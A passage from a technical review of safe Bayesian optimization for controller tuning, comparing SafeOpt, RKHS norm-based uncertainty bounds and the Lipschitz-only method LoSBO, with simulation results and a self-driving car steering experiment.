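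This guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. That is hard to justify for one fixed friction curve, and it brings back the gap between Bayesian and frequentist probability that the 2021 bound was meant to close. The random functions are sums of kernel bumps, and the user determines how large their norms are by setting the number of bumps and the range of their weights. Doubling that range roughly doubles the norms, so the user has to guess the range instead of guessing B. Tokmak and colleagues report better performance and safety than existing methods in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. These results are evidence that the estimates were good enough for those tasks, but they cannot show that the assumption holds for another machine.

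In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler use more theory and need better data, namely noise-free samples of f on ever finer sets of points. For each set, they compute the norm of s, the smallest-norm function through the samples. The norms satisfy ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖². They prove that for a sufficiently smooth f, the last term falls at least as fast as a power of h, the largest distance from any input to its nearest sample. An earlier heuristic only postulated that the computed norms follow an exponential curve.

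Their first algorithm therefore fits the curve c − c′h^b to the computed values of ‖s‖² and returns √c. If ‖s‖² is 3, 3.5 and 3.75 as h halves twice, the fitted limit is 4, so the estimated norm is 2. A second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It estimates from the samples how quickly the successive increases shrink, then adds up all the remaining increases.

The theorem guarantees that suitable constants exist, but the algorithms must estimate them from finitely many samples. They can still miss features of f narrower than the finest sample spacing, so the result is a well-founded estimate, not a certificate. The method also needs f to be smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, and it excludes the squared exponential kernel. Exact and safe samples are available when f is itself a computation, such as a slow predictive controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast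 approximation, but not when f describes friction in a joint or the effect of controller settings that might damage the machine.

### Replacing the norm with a geometric limit

In 2022, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe proposed using geometric constraints as prior knowledge. The simplest example is a known Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which f can change. They say the method produces a prediction and a smoothed uncertainty band that both satisfy the constraints.

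If the noise never exceeds a known limit E, f(x) lies within E + L|x − xᵢ| of every measurement yᵢ. This holds without a kernel or a norm bound. The engineer still has to know L and E, but both have a physical meaning. L describes how sensitive the machine is to a change of input, and E is the largest possible sensor error.

Wenzel and colleagues object that such methods have to be worked out case by case and lose much of the theory available for kernels. The methods can also be less precise. With E = 0.1 and L = 5, a single measurement leaves an uncertainty of ±0.6 at a distance of 0.1, even if f is almost flat there.

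## How the bounds led to new safe optimization methods

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, already combines an uncertainty band with a Lipschitz constant L. Trimpe's group first gave this algorithm a valid band. That band still needed the norm bound B, so they built a version that needs only L and a limit on the noise for safety.

### How SafeOpt searches

Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller. Each input x is a controller setting, f(x) is its unknown performance, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer supplies L and at least one setting known to be safe. As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

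1. It computes the band from all measurements so far. At each setting it keeps the highest lower edge and the lowest upper edge from any round.
2. It enlarges the safe set. If the lower edge at a safe setting is ℓ, every setting within a distance of (ℓ − h)/L also counts as safe, because f cannot fall below h over so short a distance.
3. It collects the candidate maximizers, which are the safe settings whose upper edge reaches the best lower edge in the safe set. No other safe setting can be the best one.
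4. It collects the candidate expanders, which are the safe settings that would add something to the safe set if their true value were at the upper edge.
5. Among all these candidates, it tries the setting where the band is widest.

If h = 0, L = 2 and the band at a safe setting runs from 0.6 to 1.4, the lower edge certifies every setting within 0.3 as safe. A true value of 1.4 would certify every setting within 0.7, so the safe setting is an expander if at least one setting within 0.7 is still outside the safe set.

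Safety depends entirely on the lower edge of the band, so a band that fails in a single round can be enough to cause harm. If the true value at one setting is 0.2, below the band, a setting 0.3 away may have a value as low as −0.4. SafeOpt would count that second setting as safe for the rest of the run, because it never lowers a lower edge or removes a setting from the safe set.

### What a guessed β or a wrong norm does

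In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the usual heuristic, β = 2, fails. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the function left the band in 2,727 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The largest standard deviation possible with this average is about 4,450, so for most functions the band must have failed either rarely or nearly always.

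Some of these failures may matter little to a search, which would hardly rely on the band far from the data. According to the preprint, the samples came from between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band with β = 2 is ±2, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

In a second, more direct test, the group ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times, and 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. They had put the threshold a little below the function's average, started each run from a safe setting and set L 10 percent above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid, so β was the only parameter they guessed.

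They then computed β from Abbasi-Yadkori's formula and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. With δ = 0.01 and B set to the function's true norm of 10, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe. When they set B too low, at 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, almost half as many as with a guessed β.

Both counts match the rates for the worst of 100 functions in the paper's summary table, so this function was evidently the worst one:

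| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance measures how far the best setting found gets from the threshold toward the true maximum. With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the permitted 1 percent, but this average is no help to an engineer whose only machine resembles the worst function. Doubling B is safe, but more than two thirds of the runs then cannot start.

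A wrong length-scale also made Real-β-SafeOpt unsafe. With a Matérn kernel whose length-scale was four times too long, the algorithm was unsafe in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1 percent.

### Assumptions an engineer can judge

Every safety parameter has to be right before the first query, but engineers have no reliable way to find B. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B. They want safety to depend only on assumptions that practitioners can clearly understand and relate to what they already know about the machine. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues add in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) that nobody can normally prove such an assumption, but an engineer must be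 able to judge whether it is realistic.

The group's candidates are L and a limit on the noise, both of which control engineers have long worked with. Fiedler and colleagues suggested in 2025 that L could come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

Assuming a limit L on the slope is also weaker than assuming a norm bound B. A valid B implies a valid L, which is B/l for the squared exponential kernel, but a limit on the slope does not bound the norm.

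The method in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) instead keeps B and uses it to limit how fast the function can change, so it needs no separate L. This helps if B is known, but if B is a guess, both the band and the extrapolation from it depend on that guess.

Practice has changed little so far. In their review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, including Menn and Trimpe (2026), report that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They acknowledge that this can produce usefully cautious behavior. That may be enough when a crash means only a lost trial.

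### LoSBO

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) changes just one step of SafeOpt. It enlarges the safe set from the measurement itself instead of from the band. If the noise never exceeds E and a query at x returns y, then f(x) is at least y − E, so every setting within

(y − E − h)/L

of x is safe. With y = 1, E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 2, the radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. A measurement below h + E certifies nothing new.

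The proof is a short induction. The starting settings are safe by assumption. Suppose the whole safe set is safe after some number of queries. LoSBO adds a new setting x′ only if y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h, and then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The enlarged set is therefore safe too, and LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting because it only chooses from this set. The guarantee is deterministic, with no failure probability δ, as long as L and E are valid. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the argument is well known in system identification, where engineers build models of machines from measurements.

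β does not appear anywhere in the proof. LoSBO still uses GP regression and the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) to decide which safe setting to try next, but a bad band can only waste queries. The user can therefore change β in the middle of a run or refit the length-scale to the data. The unknown function doesn't even have to belong to the kernel's RKHS.

Fiedler and colleagues note in the preprint that the proof also allows the noise limit to differ from setting to setting, and the limit on how far f can fall to be any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero. They also recommend considering a value of E twice as large as the true noise limit. Otherwise a safe setting just above the threshold can return a measurement below it, and the operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. In the example, doubling E to 0.2 shrinks the radius from 0.45 to 0.40.

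### How well LoSBO searches

On the 100 functions in the table, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and a final performance of 90.90 percent, compared with 82.45 percent for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. The share of runs that never started was 0.018 percent for LoSBO and 30.40 percent for Real-β-SafeOpt. LoSBO also performed better on functions from a Matérn kernel and with length-scales that were too long or too short. Fiedler and colleagues attribute its better performance to β = 2, which is too optimistic for functions with norm 10 and so makes the search less cautious. This optimism caused safety violations in SafeOpt but does not in LoSBO.

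The comparison probably flatters LoSBO, however. In the preprint, the noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the nominal noise variance λ is 0.01, about 300 times the true variance. After one measurement with k(x, x) = 1, these settings put Real-β-SafeOpt's lower edge about 1.03 below its prediction at the measured setting. LoSBO's lower limit, y − E with E = 0.02, is never more than 0.03 below the true value. With λ = 0.0001, which the theorem also allows, Real-β-SafeOpt's margin would be only 0.14. Much of its trouble in getting started may therefore come from the choice of λ. (For the single function with 2,862 unsafe runs, the preprint gives normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, so the settings behind the table are not entirely clear.)

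Small noise favors LoSBO as well. It subtracts the full E from every measurement, whereas GP regression averages the noise over neighboring measurements.

LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore properly. Under conditions on the kernel, SafeOpt provably finds the best setting that it can reach safely, but the proof requires using the same band to guide the search and certify settings, which LoSBO does not do. If β is too small, the band's upper edge at a useful expander can be too low, so the search skips that setting and stays in a small region. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but saw none in their experiments. A user can raise β without any risk, but first has to notice that the search has stopped early, which is hard when the true optimum is unknown.

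### More than three parameters

SafeOpt and LoSBO check every setting on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, the grid has a million points for three parameters and a trillion for six. According to Fiedler and colleagues, such algorithms become impractical beyond about three parameters.

Their second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. LoSBO's safe set is the union of the starting set and a ball around each measured setting. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper edge μ(x) + βσ(x), using ordinary gradient methods from several starting points, and then tries the best one. It needs no maximizer or expander sets, and LoSBO's safety proof applies without changes.

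On 100 one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The group also ran it on standard test functions with two and six inputs and on a bell-shaped function with ten. On these functions, they compared it only with random search, which is a weak baseline.

Choosing a larger L to be cautious shrinks the volume of each ball more when there are more parameters. Doubling L halves the radius, which in ten dimensions reduces the volume by a factor of 1,024. An engineer with ten parameters therefore needs a fairly tight L, which is harder to justify than a larger one.

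### Tuning a car's steering

Menn and colleagues, working with the automotive supplier ZF, extended LoSBO to several safety limits and tested it on a self-driving Opel Astra. The controller steers the car along a planned path around a closed test track, at about 55 km/h on the straights, and each query is one lap. The car must stay within 2 m of the path. On a straight, the software also simulates a sudden 1 m sideways jump, and the car's turning rate must then stay below 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. This second limit rules out controllers that take the bends well but oscillate on the straights. Each limit has its own L and E, and a new setting must satisfy both limits.

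The group scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1. If the car strays at most 1 m from the path during a lap, it has a margin of 1 m. With E = 0.1 and L = 10, this margin is enough to certify settings up to 0.09 away, or 9 percent of a parameter's range.

In simulation, neither the new algorithm nor SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several limits, violated a limit in 100 runs per experiment. When both waited for each lap to finish, they performed about equally well. The simulations therefore show that the stronger guarantee only slightly reduced performance, but they don't show that it prevented any accidents.

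On the real car, the group first tuned one parameter for 15 laps and improved the performance measure by 70 percent. They then tuned all three parameters for 13 laps, starting from settings found in the first experiment, and gained about another 28 percent. The car stayed within both limits. These experiments were the first use of a LoSBO-type algorithm on a real machine, and they showed that the certified steps are large enough to be useful. They are only weak evidence of safety, because even SafeOpt with a guessed β was safe in 96 percent of runs in the earlier tests.

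The assumptions in the study also depend on judgment. Menn and colleagues estimated L from simulations and expert knowledge. For the limit on the turning rate, they used L = 3 in the simulations but 1.5 on the car, which doubles the certified distance, and they do not explain the change. Communication faults between the systems also fed some false measurements into the search. If a false measurement was too high by more than E, it broke the noise assumption, and the proof did not cover the laps that depended on that measurement, although Menn and colleagues call the method robust to these errors.

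### Choosing L and E

A value of L that is too small is as dangerous as a B that is too small. In the example with a radius of 0.45, if the true constant were 4 instead of 2, the value at the edge of the certified region could be as low as −0.9. Stenger and colleagues say that finding an upper bound on L is "not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. But a controller's performance often worsens fastest as it approaches instability, where an engineer has no measurements and trusts the simulation least. Estimating L on the real machine requires queries that must be safe before L is known.

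SafeOpt also needs L, so LoSBO's need for it is not an extra requirement. The preprint's experiments test wrong values of B and the length-scale, but always give LoSBO a valid L. They therefore don't measure how much harm a plausible mistake in L would do, and the case for preferring L to B rests on how well engineers understand L.

The noise limit E is a new requirement, and normal noise can't strictly satisfy it because it is unbounded. This matters little in practice. Only a measurement that is too high can make LoSBO certify an unsafe setting, and normal noise exceeds 3.3 standard deviations upward about once in 2,000 measurements. Setting E to that value keeps the probability of any such error in 20 queries below 1 percent. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic, like SafeOpt's, but still needs no norm bound.

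In controller tuning, the noise includes everything that differs between two trials of the same setting, such as a gust of wind, so the sensor's data sheet is not enough to determine E. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) offers an alternative that works with any noise the user can sample from. However, it assumes the RKHS norm is known, an assumption LoSBO was designed to avoid.
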